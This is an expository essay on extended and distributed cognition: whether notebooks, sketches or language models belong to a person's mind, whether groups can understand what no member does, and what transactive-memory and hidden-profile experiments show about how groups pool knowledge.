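This is the right conclusion about Tom, but the reason isn't quite right, because the conditions fit Barbara rather badly too. Her paper starts out blank, so there is nothing on it to endorse, and a sensible engineer checks her sketch as she goes. A better way to distinguish them is that Barbara already has the skill to work out an answer with pen and paper, while Tom would have to acquire it. If he works through the course, he will understand something new, and most of the change will be in him.

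### Depending on a tool without containing it

Some critics reject the whole idea of extended cognition. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a process can depend on something without having it as a part. Wheeler, in *The Edge of Thought*, explains the distinction with skilled bartenders, who take out the right glass for each drink as they hear the order. Different drinks come in differently shaped glasses, so the row of empty glasses shows what to pour and in what sequence, and the bartender has much less to remember. On the extended view, the glasses are part of the bartender's memory, while on the embedded view, which Robert Rupert proposed in 2004, the bartender does all the remembering and uses the glasses to reduce how much there is to remember.

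Clark and Chalmers point out that taking away the external component makes a person less capable, just as removing part of the brain would. That isn't enough to answer Adams and Aizawa, because switching off the lamp on Barbara's desk would also make her less capable, and nobody thinks the lamp is part of her mind. A defender can reply that the sketch, unlike the lamp, represents the plane. If Barbara draws an arrow the wrong way round, she may conclude that the plane rolls to the right, whereas a dimmer lamp only makes it harder for her to see. But few people would call a road sign part of a driver's thinking, even though it also represents something and drivers who misread it take the wrong turning.

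Both sides therefore need some account of what makes a process cognitive. Critics have looked for one in the psychology of memory. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, for example, and they remember pairs of words better if they have thought up the connection between them. A notebook shows neither effect. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, replies that the parity principle is a test in which we imagine the notebook's work going on inside a head and judge whether it would be cognitive, and that the details of the human brain were never meant to be the standard. Somebody who recalled the middle of a list as well as the ends would still have a memory, though an unusual one.

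Clark prefers to judge what counts as cognitive by our ordinary sense of the word, because he suspects that the mechanisms of the mind are too varied for any single theory to cover. Wheeler thinks this is a mistake, because most people take it for granted that thinking happens inside the body. If a protester had stolen Richard Rogers's plans for Terminal 5 at Heathrow, he argues, nobody would have thought that part of the architect's mind was missing. Wheeler defends extended cognition, but he agrees with Adams and Aizawa that it needs a scientific account of what makes something cognitive, one that doesn't assume in advance where cognition happens. He does not supply that account in that paper.

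His example also weakens one of Toon's arguments. Toon says that people disagree about whether Otto believes what is in his notebook but readily say that Barbara understands Dutch roll, and he hopes this will help the case for extended cognition. People probably would say that Barbara understands it, just as they would say that an architect has a detailed design in mind when many of the details are only in her drawings. But neither statement is about where the thinking takes place, and if asked directly, most people would probably say it takes place in the head.

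Chalmers later raised a different worry, which Wheeler discusses in the chapter about the bartender. We naturally think of perception as where the world affects the mind, and of action as where the mind affects the world. On that view, the glasses the bartender looks at and moves seem to be outside her mind, as does Barbara's sketch. Clark and Chalmers had already replied to a similar point in 1998. They argued that if Otto and his notebook are one system, then what happens when he reads it is more like information passing between two parts of a brain. They mention the robot in the *Terminator* films, whose memories are still memories even though it sees them displayed in front of it. The reply is consistent, but it only works for someone who already accepts that Otto and the notebook are one system. Wheeler is also suspicious of it, since the bartender is plainly using her sight.

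### What the two sides agree on

None of this changes what Barbara can do. Without paper, she can recall the principles and the facts about the plane, but she can't connect them and may not be able to say whether increasing one quantity would raise or lower another. With paper, she can explain the motion and answer questions about other wings. Defenders of extended cognition say that her understanding includes the paper. On the embedded view, as Toon describes it, her understanding is a hybrid of something cognitive in her head and something non-cognitive on the desk. On either view, a psychologist studying her understanding should let her use paper.

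An opponent could also say that understanding is an ability that belongs to Barbara alone, just as a pianist's skill belongs to the pianist even though she needs a piano. Toon replies that understanding would then be one kind of mental process when Barbara uses diagrams and another when she uses formulas, so the concept would lose its unity. That loss seems minor, since different people may well come to understand the same thing in different ways.

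For most practical purposes, it is more useful to know which tools a person needs than whether those tools are part of her mind. An airline can rely on Barbara to explain a Dutch roll if she has an afternoon and a desk, but not if she is in the cockpit during one and has no time to draw. The same definition of understanding applies in both situations, as long as we say what she has available.

### Generative AI as an extension of the mind

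In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model can itself have an extended memory, as Otto does. They built a system called Digital Andy, which combines one of OpenAI's models with a database of 58 of Clark's books and papers, almost a million words. When a user types a question, an app searches the database for the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. When asked who Otto was, the model with its default settings commented on the Germanic origins of the name, but with the passages it identified him as the man with the notebook.

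Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not extended in the way Otto is, because Otto decides to consult his notebook, whereas the app looks up information before the model receives the question. The three of them disagree about how much this matters, and they add that models which themselves determine when to search come closer to Otto's case.

Clark and Chalmers also consider an Inga who carries a notebook although she already knows the address. If she relies on the notebook, they see no reason to treat it differently from Otto's, but if she looks at it and then ignores it, it is not part of her memory. A person who asks a language model a question starts the search herself, as Otto does, and the model isn't ruled out as part of her mind just because she could have worked out the answer alone. Whether it can be part of her mind then depends on the conditions that Clark and Chalmers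 set out.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Barbara's pen and paper | A language model on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably available | He always has it with him | She can find some almost anywhere | Yes, given a charged battery and a connection |
| Easily accessible | He finds the address quickly | She can start drawing at once | An answer usually takes seconds |
| Automatically endorsed | He doesn't check the entry | She should check the sketch | A careful user checks the answer and a careless one doesn't |
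| Endorsed in the past (disputed) | He wrote it down because he accepted it | The sheet starts out blank | The user has usually never seen the answer before |

Availability and access are no longer much of an obstacle. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought it unusual for someone to rely on computers all day and be good at using them, but this now describes an ordinary office worker. The difficulty is endorsement. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that users shouldn't automatically accept what a language model produces, because models are often confident when they are wrong. They conclude that a model someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". The overconfidence studies they cite tested models from 2025 or earlier, but the argument holds as long as models still make some mistakes that users can't easily spot.

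Someone who believes everything the model produces meets the conditions and someone who checks it doesn't, which oddly implies that the credulous user has the larger mind. This may be acceptable for belief, since people believe many things without checking them, but not for understanding. Someone who accepts a proof only because a machine produced it understands it no better than someone who accepts it only because a teacher said it was right. Automatic endorsement can help to explain why Otto has a belief about the museum, but it can't give anyone an understanding of Dutch roll.

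Other writers have looked for categories that fit AI better. Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", from a 2019 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, because it doesn't require the user to endorse the tool's output automatically. The term also allows that an adaptive tool may weaken the ability it extends or manipulate the person who relies on it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for work that falls between a person's internally directed intentions and the contribution of an external process. Both terms are useful because a language model does more than store what its user wrote down.

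The evidence on whether such tools weaken people's unaided abilities is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills. They also cite a study of 19 experienced doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they began using AI. But differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the drop, and a calculator, unlike an AI model, does not compose an explanation. Neither result is much help in predicting what would happen to Barbara's grasp of aerodynamics if she stopped drawing and asked a model instead.

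Language models have changed Tom's case more than Barbara's. With only a lecture course, he would have needed weeks to answer the question about swept wings, but now he can read out a good answer in seconds, so his lack of understanding no longer shows in slow, hesitant answers. By the parity principle, the model's work might count as part of his thinking, since we would call it thinking if it went on in his head. But Otto's notebook only stores an address, and Barbara uses paper to keep track of the steps while making the connections herself. If the model makes the connections and Tom passes them on, he is in much the same position as if he had telephoned Barbara.

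Clark and Chalmers would give that telephone call some weight, because they think another person can sometimes do the job of the notebook. They suggest that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. Similarly, Tom might be said to believe whatever Barbara would tell him about planes, if he always asked her and always trusted the answer, but he still wouldn't understand Dutch roll. If Tom and Barbara together have any understanding that she lacks on her own, it has to come from something other than his trust in her.

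## Whether a group can understand what none of its members understands

Large physics experiments also depend on trust, but often nobody in them is in Barbara's position. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. On the traditional view, a person knows something only if she has good evidence for it. None of the 99 could have gathered and checked all the evidence alone, yet it would be strange to say that nobody knew the result. So either a physicist can know the result without having the evidence, by trusting the colleagues who have it, or it is the group that knows it.

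A person can learn a fact by trusting a colleague but cannot come to understand it that way. So if nobody on the team understands the whole experiment, either the team as a group understands it or there are only individuals who each understand a part.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who observed experiments at CERN, leaned towards locating knowledge in the group. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she described large collaborations in which the experiment had largely replaced the individual physicist as the knower. In *Epistemic Dependence and Collective Scientific Knowledge* (2014), De Ridder ties collective knowledge to a strong form of mutual dependence, in which scientists need each other to justify a result.

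Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, thinks that we should rule out two more modest descriptions before crediting a group with knowledge. A scientist's colleagues may simply help her to know something, or their work may become part of her own thinking, as Otto's notebook is supposed to be part of his. The knowledge is then still hers, as long as her own skill explains a significant part of the success.

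### Counting the members who understand

In *Group Understanding*, Boyd distinguishes three positions. Nihilists hold that groups understand things only in a metaphorical sense. On the deflationary view, a group understands something when all or most of its members do. On the inflationary view, a group's understanding doesn't depend solely on its members' understanding, so a group may understand something that none of its members understands. Boyd resists nihilism mainly because of what groups can do, though he grants that this is not proof. For example, a laboratory can explain why a drug works and apply the explanation to a related problem, and if one person did this, we would say that she understood the drug.

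Only some collections of people are candidates for group understanding. Kallestrup, in *Who Knows?*, requires that the members have particular roles, agree on their aims and how to pursue them, and intend to act together. A university committee can meet these conditions, but the inhabitants of Edinburgh don't, even if they all know the same thing.

Kallestrup also describes a case from Frederick Schmitt in which every member of a group knows something the group does not. All the jurors in a trial have heard from a reliable source that the defendant caused an accident, but the judge tells them to ignore this because it is hearsay. The other evidence leaves room for reasonable doubt. Each juror knows who caused the accident, but the jury doesn't, because it may use only admissible evidence.

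Boyd imagines two historians who disagree about why Rome fell. Celine blames barbarian invasions and Tamika blames corruption. Either cause would have been enough, so each historian understands part of what happened. But together they can't give a consistent explanation or agree on what follows from it, and Boyd concludes that the pair doesn't understand why Rome fell. A deflationist could reply that the question is too vague, and that if we ask instead who understands that corruption brought Rome down, only Tamika does, which isn't a majority of the pair.

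Boyd shows that this more careful version, which goes through the members' reasons one by one, runs into a familiar problem about voting. Suppose three engineers investigate why a bridge fell.

| | Rust was a cause | Heavy lorries were a cause | It fell because of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group adopts each reason a majority accepts and then combines them, it arrives at Clara's explanation. If the group votes on the whole explanation instead, the members reject it by two to one. Deflationists therefore have to say which procedure counts, and combining the reasons gives the group an explanation that only one member believes.

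### Who does the grasping

The inflationary view doesn't need to count members, but it has to explain who sees how a group's representations fit together if no member does. Boyd calls this the problem of distributed grasping. Saying where the representations are is much easier, since they can be in people's heads, in files or on a chart.

Boyd's answer starts from physical grasping. A man has fallen into a fast river, and four friends on the bank hold the other end of his rope. None of them could hold on alone, but together they can pull him in and steer him round obstacles. He thinks that a group grasps an explanation in a similar way. The group must represent the fact and the reasons for it, and its members must rely on each other. Each member must also recognise that she is contributing to a shared goal she couldn't reach alone. If one friend is a bodybuilder who does all the pulling while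 the others just touch the rope, only he has a grip on it. In a large laboratory, members can rely on their own team while the teams rely on each other.

Boyd then compares two car repair shops whose specialists in engines, brakes and wheels are equally good. At Dependable Autobody, each car passes from one specialist to the next, and the specialists trust each other's work. At Dysfunctional Autobody, the specialists hardly talk and constantly recheck each other's work. Suppose faults in a car's brakes and wheel alignment combine to make an odd noise. Either shop would get rid of the noise, but Boyd says that only Dependable Autobody could explain it, because its specialists talk to each other and can find a problem that lies between their areas.

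The example supports the role of talking more convincingly than the role of trust. Hutchins's navigation teams caught errors because the sailors checked each other's numbers, and this didn't make the teams understand navigation any less. Mutual reliance also isn't enough, since two mechanics could trust each other completely, and know that neither can manage alone, without anyone connecting the brakes with the alignment. They make that connection by talking. But once the brake specialist can tell the owner how the two faults produce the noise, she seems to understand the problem herself.

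Boyd considers a version of this objection, that a group may only produce understanding that an individual then possesses. He replies that no mechanic at Dependable Autobody understands how to fix a whole car, so if that understanding belongs to anything, it belongs to the group. But perhaps neither the group nor any mechanic understands the whole car, and there are only specialists who understand its brakes, its engine and so on. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, similarly distinguishes producing knowledge from possessing it, and argues that individual experts can still know what people produce collectively.

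That seems right for a noise, but not for an explanation that is too long for one person to follow. Suppose a question about the telephone network requires forty specialists, each of whom understands only her own step and the ones next to it. If the question changes, they adjust their steps until they agree on a new answer. The group can handle a what-if question even though nobody can follow the answer from beginning to end. This would be a better example for Boyd than the repair shop, because no member ends up with the complete explanation.

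### A theory that the group endorses and its members reject

Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, also argues that a group can understand what no member does, but she doesn't rely on grasping. On her definition, a person understands a phenomenon only if they reasonably endorse an adequate and intelligible epistemic mediator that accounts for it. An epistemic mediator is something that gives them access to the phenomenon, such as a theory, a thought experiment or a map.

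| Term | Meaning | Applied to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for | Sheds light on the phenomenon so that someone can deal with it, with or without explaining it | It shows how the streets connect but not why they run that way |
| Adequate | Gives accurate information to a user with the right skills, even if it isn't literally true | It draws the main roads too wide, but a visitor can still find the station |
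| Intelligible | The user can read it and reason with it | She can plan a route that nobody has marked |
| Endorses | Takes it to be good enough for finding out the truth, and doesn't just go along with it for some other purpose | She relies on it to find out where things are |
| Reasonably | It compares well with the alternatives and fits what she already believes | She has no better map, and it matches the streets she knows |

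Malfatti's first example is a panel of experts who have to recommend a treatment for COVID-19 quickly. They favour different accounts of the disease, so the panel adopts everyone's second choice, which none of them endorses but which turns out to be right. Malfatti sees two problems with this case. The panel may have merely accepted a compromise, and it was lucky that the compromise was correct.

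Her main example avoids both problems. A school asks its science teachers to answer pupils' questions about climate change. The teachers all privately deny that people are causing it. They study the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change together, come to understand the theory, and agree to follow the scientific community as a group. They can explain what difference it makes if a pupil cycles to school instead of coming by car. According to Malfatti, no teacher understands climate change, because none of them endorses the theory, but the group does endorse it. The group has no conflicting views of its own, and it would give the same answers at another school.

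Critics could say that the teachers are just doing their job. They want to meet the head's expectations and protect the pupils from their own fatalism, which sounds more like acceptance than endorsement. Malfatti replies that the teachers treat the scientific consensus as evidence that the group can't ignore.

A more serious difficulty is that every teacher can already explain the theory and answer new questions with it. The group adds a commitment to the theory but no further grasp of it. Malfatti replies in a note that one could change the example so that the group has abilities its members lack, as Boyd does, and that a difference in any one condition for understanding is enough to make the understanding collective. If so, the example shows that a group can be committed to a theory its members reject. It doesn't help with the telephone network, where people believe what they know but no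 one knows enough.

### When to treat a group as an agent

In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) defines understanding purely in terms of abilities. A subject understands something if it has enough of the appropriate abilities, such as correcting its course after a setback and answering what-if questions. He doesn't require any particular mental state, because we can't inspect other people's minds and would say that somebody with all the abilities understood, even if her mental state were unusual.

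Groups clearly have abilities, so he needs a criterion for when these belong to the group and not just to its members. He adapts an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and proposes that something is an epistemic agent if treating it as one, with beliefs, aims and methods, helps us to explain or predict what it does. To see when this is worth doing for a group, he imagines three groups taking the same exam:

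- In the Composite Class, each person adds his or her own answers. The result is a jumble, and treating the class as one agent explains nothing.
- In the Summative Class, the members write down whatever most of them agree on. The answers are coherent, but we can predict them just as easily from what the members believe.
- On the Expert Planet, each inhabitant plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet answers as the expert would, and what the inhabitants themselves believe about the exam has no direct effect on the answers.

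Delarivière's criterion has two parts. The group's behaviour must show a pattern that makes it useful to treat the group as an agent, and that pattern must not translate straightforwardly into the members' beliefs and aims. The Expert Planet meets both conditions, while the Summative Class meets only the first.

The second condition comes in degrees. If one member thinks 3 + 2 is 4, another thinks it is 6, and the group averages their answers, the result of 5 is new but easy to trace to the members. Delarivière compares more complicated procedures to composing a novel from every other sentence of existing books. Each sentence has its own author, but the novel's character comes from the method of selection.

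Delarivière leaves open whether any real group qualifies. His criterion also has an odd consequence, because it depends on how easily we can trace the group's behaviour to its members. If a sociologist found a simple enough account of how a laboratory reaches its conclusions, the laboratory would no longer count as the one that understands, though nothing in it would have changed. Delarivière accepts that the difference lies in what the explanation gains, not in how the group functions. His criterion is therefore a good guide for describing a group, but a less natural test of whether the group understands.

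### Thinking together without a group mind

In *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007), the philosopher Ronald Giere accepted that people and instruments form distributed cognitive systems, but argued that only the people in such a system know the scientific results it produces. He grouped knowing with believing, intending and being conscious, and saw nothing to gain by attributing any of these to a laboratory. In one of his examples, astronomers used the Hubble Space Telescope together with a cluster of galaxies more than two billion light-years away that acts as a lens, so if the whole system had a mind, that mind would extend as far as the cluster.

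One possible reply, from Kallestrup, is that we credit groups with discoveries and blame them for failing to act on what they know, whereas we don't praise flowers for knowing when to blossom. Giere could answer that we can hold a company responsible without supposing that it has a mind. His position implies that a system can produce results that nobody fully understands, but this isn't absurd, since Bucciarelli said the same of the telephone network. If understanding requires only representation and grasping, as the definition used here says, a group's lack of consciousness doesn't settle whether it can understand.

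Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, grants that a group could in principle have a mind of its own but denies that solving problems together is evidence that it does. He mainly criticizes an argument by Georg Theiner and two colleagues, who applied the parity principle to groups. On their version, when a group does something that we would call a cognitive process if it happened in someone's head, the group is carrying out that process.

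Ludwig starts with what we mean when we say that a group did something. "We lifted the piano" means that the piano went up and that each of us helped to bring this about, not that there was an extra lifter. Likewise, "we solved the problem" means only that each of us contributed to the solution. Theiner and his colleagues point out that a person would need sophisticated strategies, such as planning, to solve certain puzzles alone. Ludwig replies that this doesn't show that a group which solves them has planned as a group. That inference would also make a group that lifts a piano a single lifter, because a person who lifted it alone would be one.

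He then argues that the parity principle fails on either reading. If a group only has to give the same answers as a person to the same questions, the principle is false, because how the answers come about also matters. If the steps in between have to be the same too, we must already know whether those steps are cognitive, and imagining them inside a head doesn't help us decide.

Theiner and his colleagues also discuss people who walk across a campus lawn and tend to follow each other's tracks. The resulting paths can come close to the shortest network that connects the buildings, and finding that network is a hard mathematical problem. Ludwig says that the walkers haven't solved it, because none of them was trying to, but that university planners would have solved it if they had arranged for the paths to form this way. He also distinguishes carrying information from representing something.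 The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but they don't represent it, because a representation is the kind of thing that can be wrong.

People who assemble a radio together are a harder case for Ludwig, because they share a goal. Each remembers different steps and knows whom to ask about the others. He thinks their individual memories and the prompts they give each other fully explain the result, so there is no need for a group memory as well. He compares the group's knowledge to a house design that is spread over separate blueprints, one for each floor, and that no mind contains in full.

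Delarivière replies that a complete explanation in terms of the parts may exist and still be useless, as when someone tries to explain a person's beliefs neuron by neuron. He also rejects the distinction Ludwig needs between real agents and things that merely behave like agents. Boyd can say that mutual reliance adds something to mere cooperation, but this reliance consists of what individual members think about each other, so Ludwig could accept it without accepting a group mind.

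Ludwig is right that distributed cognition alone doesn't show that a group understands anything. But a group can have an ability that doesn't appear in any list of what its members know. If Dependable Autobody moved its brake specialist to another building and stopped her from talking to the others, nobody would forget anything, but the shop could no longer explain the noise. The shop's ability depends on how its members work together, and this can matter a great deal regardless of whether we call the ability understanding.

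### The Chinese room

In a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes with those in the book, follows the rules and passes back other shapes, which are excellent answers. The man still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

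According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the systems reply answer that understanding can occur inside a person without being his own. If the man had just answered questions in Chinese about a story and someone then asked him about it in English, he would have no idea what it was about. The defenders take this as a sign that he is running a second system, which may understand things that he doesn't. Searle thinks there is only one mind there, but his example doesn't prove it. It shows that following the rules doesn't give the man an understanding of Chinese, but defenders of the systems reply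 never claimed that it did.

In a related objection, the philosopher Ned Block found it absurd that the whole population of China could have a mind by imitating neurons. Delarivière replies that our sense of absurdity may be a poor guide to such unlikely cases, and that anyone who denies that the Expert Planet understands has to say what it lacks that the expert has.

Searle's argument is more relevant to the Expert Planet than to a repair shop. Each mechanic understands part of the car, whereas the man in the room understands nothing about the messages he handles. We therefore can't use Searle's example to decide whether people who understand the parts can together understand the whole. But he is right that correct output isn't enough for understanding, as the look-up table of falling distances shows.

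### A crew, a library and an assembly line

Three cases show how these accounts differ. The first is the Palau's navigation team after the gyrocompass failed. The second is a library that contains an accurate description of the whole telephone network but has no readers. The third is an assembly line that makes radios, where each worker follows a card describing one step and never communicates with the others. The table shows what each account implies about whether the team understands how to fix the ship's position, whether the library understands the network and whether the line understands radios.

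| Account | The crew | The library | The assembly line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationary view | Only if most members understand the method | No, it has no members | No, each worker knows one step |
| Boyd | Yes, the sailors rely on each other and have the representations | No, nobody relies on anyone | Probably not, since nothing on the line represents how a radio works |
| Malfatti | Yes, if the team stands by a method it can use and has reason to trust | No, nobody endorses the description | No, the line endorses no account of radios |
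| Delarivière | Perhaps, if the team's behaviour is hard to trace to its members | No, it has no abilities | No, its abilities are too narrow and easy to trace |
| Giere | No, only the sailors can | No | No |
| Ludwig | Its success doesn't show that it does | No, a library isn't a thinker | Its output doesn't show that it does |
| Searle | Its success isn't enough to show it | No, symbols alone aren't enough | Correct output isn't enough to show it |

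The crew is a less clear example of group understanding than it looks. Boyd uses it to argue that groups have knowledge, because no one on the bridge could have brought the ship in alone. But that may only be because one person has to take bearings while another plots them. An experienced navigator may well have understood how to correct a magnetic compass. If Hutchins is right that nothing on the bridge represented the new division of labour, Boyd's and Malfatti's accounts imply that the team didn't understand that division. On Delarivière's account, the team had at most a few of the relevant abilities, since it could use the new arrangement but not explain it.

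No account says the library understands the network, though a library may be enough for knowledge. The philosopher Alexander Bird (2010) imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery in a journal. The scientist dies and everybody else forgets it, until a researcher looks through the indexes and finds it again. Bird thinks the scientific community knew it all along, because the result had passed the usual checks and anyone who needed it could find it. If the library's readers might return, he could say something similar about the telephone network. But somebody would have to read the books and make the connections to work out what would happen if an exchange failed in a way the books don't describe.

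The assembly line reveals a gap in Boyd's definition. Workers who never speak can still rely on each other in his sense, because they can know that they are contributing to a shared goal and couldn't reach it alone. They don't count as a group that understands the radio because they have no representation of why it works and aren't trying to understand it. If a customer wants a radio that runs on a different voltage, nobody on the line can say which steps would have to change. The engineer who designed the line probably can, just as the planners could explain the paths on the lawn.

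Kallestrup, following Bird, describes two experts who never discuss their work. A physicist confirms an interpretation of string theory, and a mathematician proves that if this interpretation is right, parallel universes exist. An assistant who understands neither part puts their results into a paper he has already drafted. Kallestrup concludes that the team knows that parallel universes exist, though none of its members does. Even if that is right, the team doesn't yet understand why they exist. If a new measurement forced the physicist to change the interpretation slightly, the team couldn't say whether the proof still applied until the two experts talked.

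## When people pool what they know, and when they only think they can

The physicist and the mathematician each have to know that the other has something to contribute before they can usefully talk. The programmers who built the DMS-100 likewise had to know that George was the person to ask about old equipment. This shared knowledge of which member of a group knows what is called transactive memory, a term the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who first studied it in couples, coined in the 1980s. If one partner keeps track of birthdays and the other of when the car needs a service, each can rely on what the other remembers without having to remember it too.

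### Learning to build a radio together

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, tested whether transactive memory makes a work group better at its job. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, people who had trained in a group worked with the same group, and those who had trained alone joined new ones. Each group of three recalled the procedure and then built a radio. The groups that had trained together recalled more and built better radios.

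Judges watched videotapes of the groups and looked for signs of transactive memory: whether members specialised in remembering different parts of the procedure, worked together smoothly, and trusted each other's knowledge of radios. Liang and colleagues concluded that training together helped mainly because it gave the groups a transactive memory.

In 1996, Moreland, Argote and Krishnan tested whether getting to know each other was enough to explain why people who trained together did better. They gave some groups of separately trained people a team-building exercise and reshuffled some of the groups that had trained together. Neither kind of group did as well as those that trained together and stayed together. In 2000, Moreland and Myaskovsky trained people alone, then told each group which member was good at what. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together. Lewis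 and Herndon (2011) reviewed the research since the original experiment and reported that laboratory and workplace studies had consistently linked transactive memory to better performance.

Like the workers on the assembly line, though, these groups could build a radio without understanding it. With transactive memory, people know whom to ask, but the person they ask still has to be able to work out the answer.

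### Facts that only one member has

Knowing whom to ask also doesn't help much if nobody realises there is something to ask about. Suppose a town's telephones have stopped working, and three engineers have to decide whether the cause is a cut cable or a faulty exchange. There are seven clues, all equally strong.

| Engineer | Clues that point to the cable | Clues that point to the exchange |
|---|---|---|
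| First | Digging nearby, crackling the day before, old insulation | An alarm at the exchange, a recent software update |
| Second | The same three | The same alarm, a similar fault last year |
| Third | The same three | The same alarm, signs of overheating |
| All together | Three clues | Four clues |

Each engineer has three clues that point to the cable and only two that point to the exchange, so all three come to the meeting blaming the cable and would unanimously vote for the wrong answer. They can find the right answer only if each of them shares the clues that the others don't have. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and researchers now also use it to test teams of AI agents. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains the idea with an example that has the same structure.

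*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the design. Students in groups of four chose between three invented candidates for student president, each described by 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and all three had four bad points. In some groups, everyone read everything. In others, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, so A looked poor to each of them even though the group together had all the facts about him. The instructions warned everyone that other members might have different information.

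| What the students read | Preferred A before the discussion | Preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone read all the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Facts split so that most students favoured B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Facts split so that some students favoured B and others C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion made the students' one-sided impressions slightly worse. Stasser and Titus had expected the groups in the last row to do better than those in the second, because students who disagree have a reason to compare notes, but they found no sign of this. In 25 groups, exactly three of the four students agreed before the discussion, and 24 of these groups chose the majority's candidate. Only seven of the groups with split information chose A, and in each of those at least two members had preferred him from the start.

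Facts that everyone knows come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each member of a group of four has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to only one member has a 30 percent chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the candidate they already favour. After the discussions, students in the groups with split information remembered more good things about the winner, most of which they had all read beforehand.

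"Best" meant only that A had more good points, and a student who cared a great deal about one issue could reasonably have preferred B. Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998) avoided this problem by asking groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, a question with a correct answer. These groups also talked more about the facts everyone had than about the unshared ones, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many unshared facts they discussed.

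In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information. The meta-analysis also compared two measures of how well a group pools what it knows, the proportion of unshared facts that come up at least once and the proportion of the discussion that is about them. Both were associated with better decisions, the first more strongly. This makes sense, because the engineers gain nothing by returning to the software update five times if nobody mentions the overheating. It made no difference whether groups met in person or communicated through computers.

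Mentioning a fact isn't always enough, because people also judge it by the opinion they already hold. Two later experiments on this tendency suggested that almost half of all groups would fail even if every relevant fact was mentioned. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, therefore argue that the group's discussion and each member's own processing of the information both have to be thorough and unbiased.

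Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a set of clues and asked them to identify the guilty suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when the critical clues were split among the members. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. Acquaintances may know better what to ask each other, or they may simply find it easier to contradict the majority.

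A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the facts are more strongly stacked against the best option.

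### Too much talk, too early

Hutchins used computer simulations in *Cognition in the Wild* to argue that groups can do worse when they communicate more. He treats forming an interpretation as fitting hypotheses together. Some hypotheses support each other, others exclude each other, and evidence makes some of them more likely. A good interpretation is consistent and agrees with the evidence. Each member of a simulated group is a small network of such hypotheses, and members communicate by passing the strength of their beliefs to one another.

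A single network shows confirmation bias: once it leans towards an interpretation, it gives too little weight to evidence against it. If the members of a group don't communicate, the group can still hold several interpretations, because its members begin with different expectations, see different evidence or connect their hypotheses differently. As Hutchins made the members more persuasive, they rushed in groups towards one interpretation or the other and then hardly responded to new evidence. He concludes that a group whose members communicate richly enough could be more biased than any one of them. He also cites a 1982 experiment in which witnesses to a crime described the suspect together. Their joint descriptions were more complete than the individual ones but contained significantly more invented details, many of them stereotypes.

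Smart and Shadbolt (2012), in *Dynamics of Team Sensemaking*, ran a similar simulation in which four simulated team members have to decide whether an unseen animal is a cat or a bird. Fur and meowing support "cat", feathers and tweeting support "bird", and each conclusion suppresses the other. Every member starts out expecting a bird, with a strength of 0.5. The evidence they receive is measured on the same scale and points to a cat.

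| Member | Evidence for a cat | Evidence for a bird | Conclusion without communication | Conclusion when all communicate at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Cat | Bird |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | Cat | Bird |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | Undecided | Bird |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | Bird | Bird |
| Total | 1.7 | 0.7 | | |

When members communicated at every fourth step, the results were much the same as without communication. In runs of 30 steps, members who communicated only during the first five all settled on the bird, but those who waited until steps 16 to 20 ended up roughly where they would have been alone.

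The members seem to go wrong because they all expected a bird before they received any evidence. When they communicate early, each hears three others lean towards a bird and becomes more confident, although the others are partly repeating what she already assumed. When Smart and Shadbolt let members report features but not conclusions, constant communication still led all four to conclude that it was a bird. By the time a member reports how strongly she believes there are feathers, her expectation of a bird has already affected that belief.

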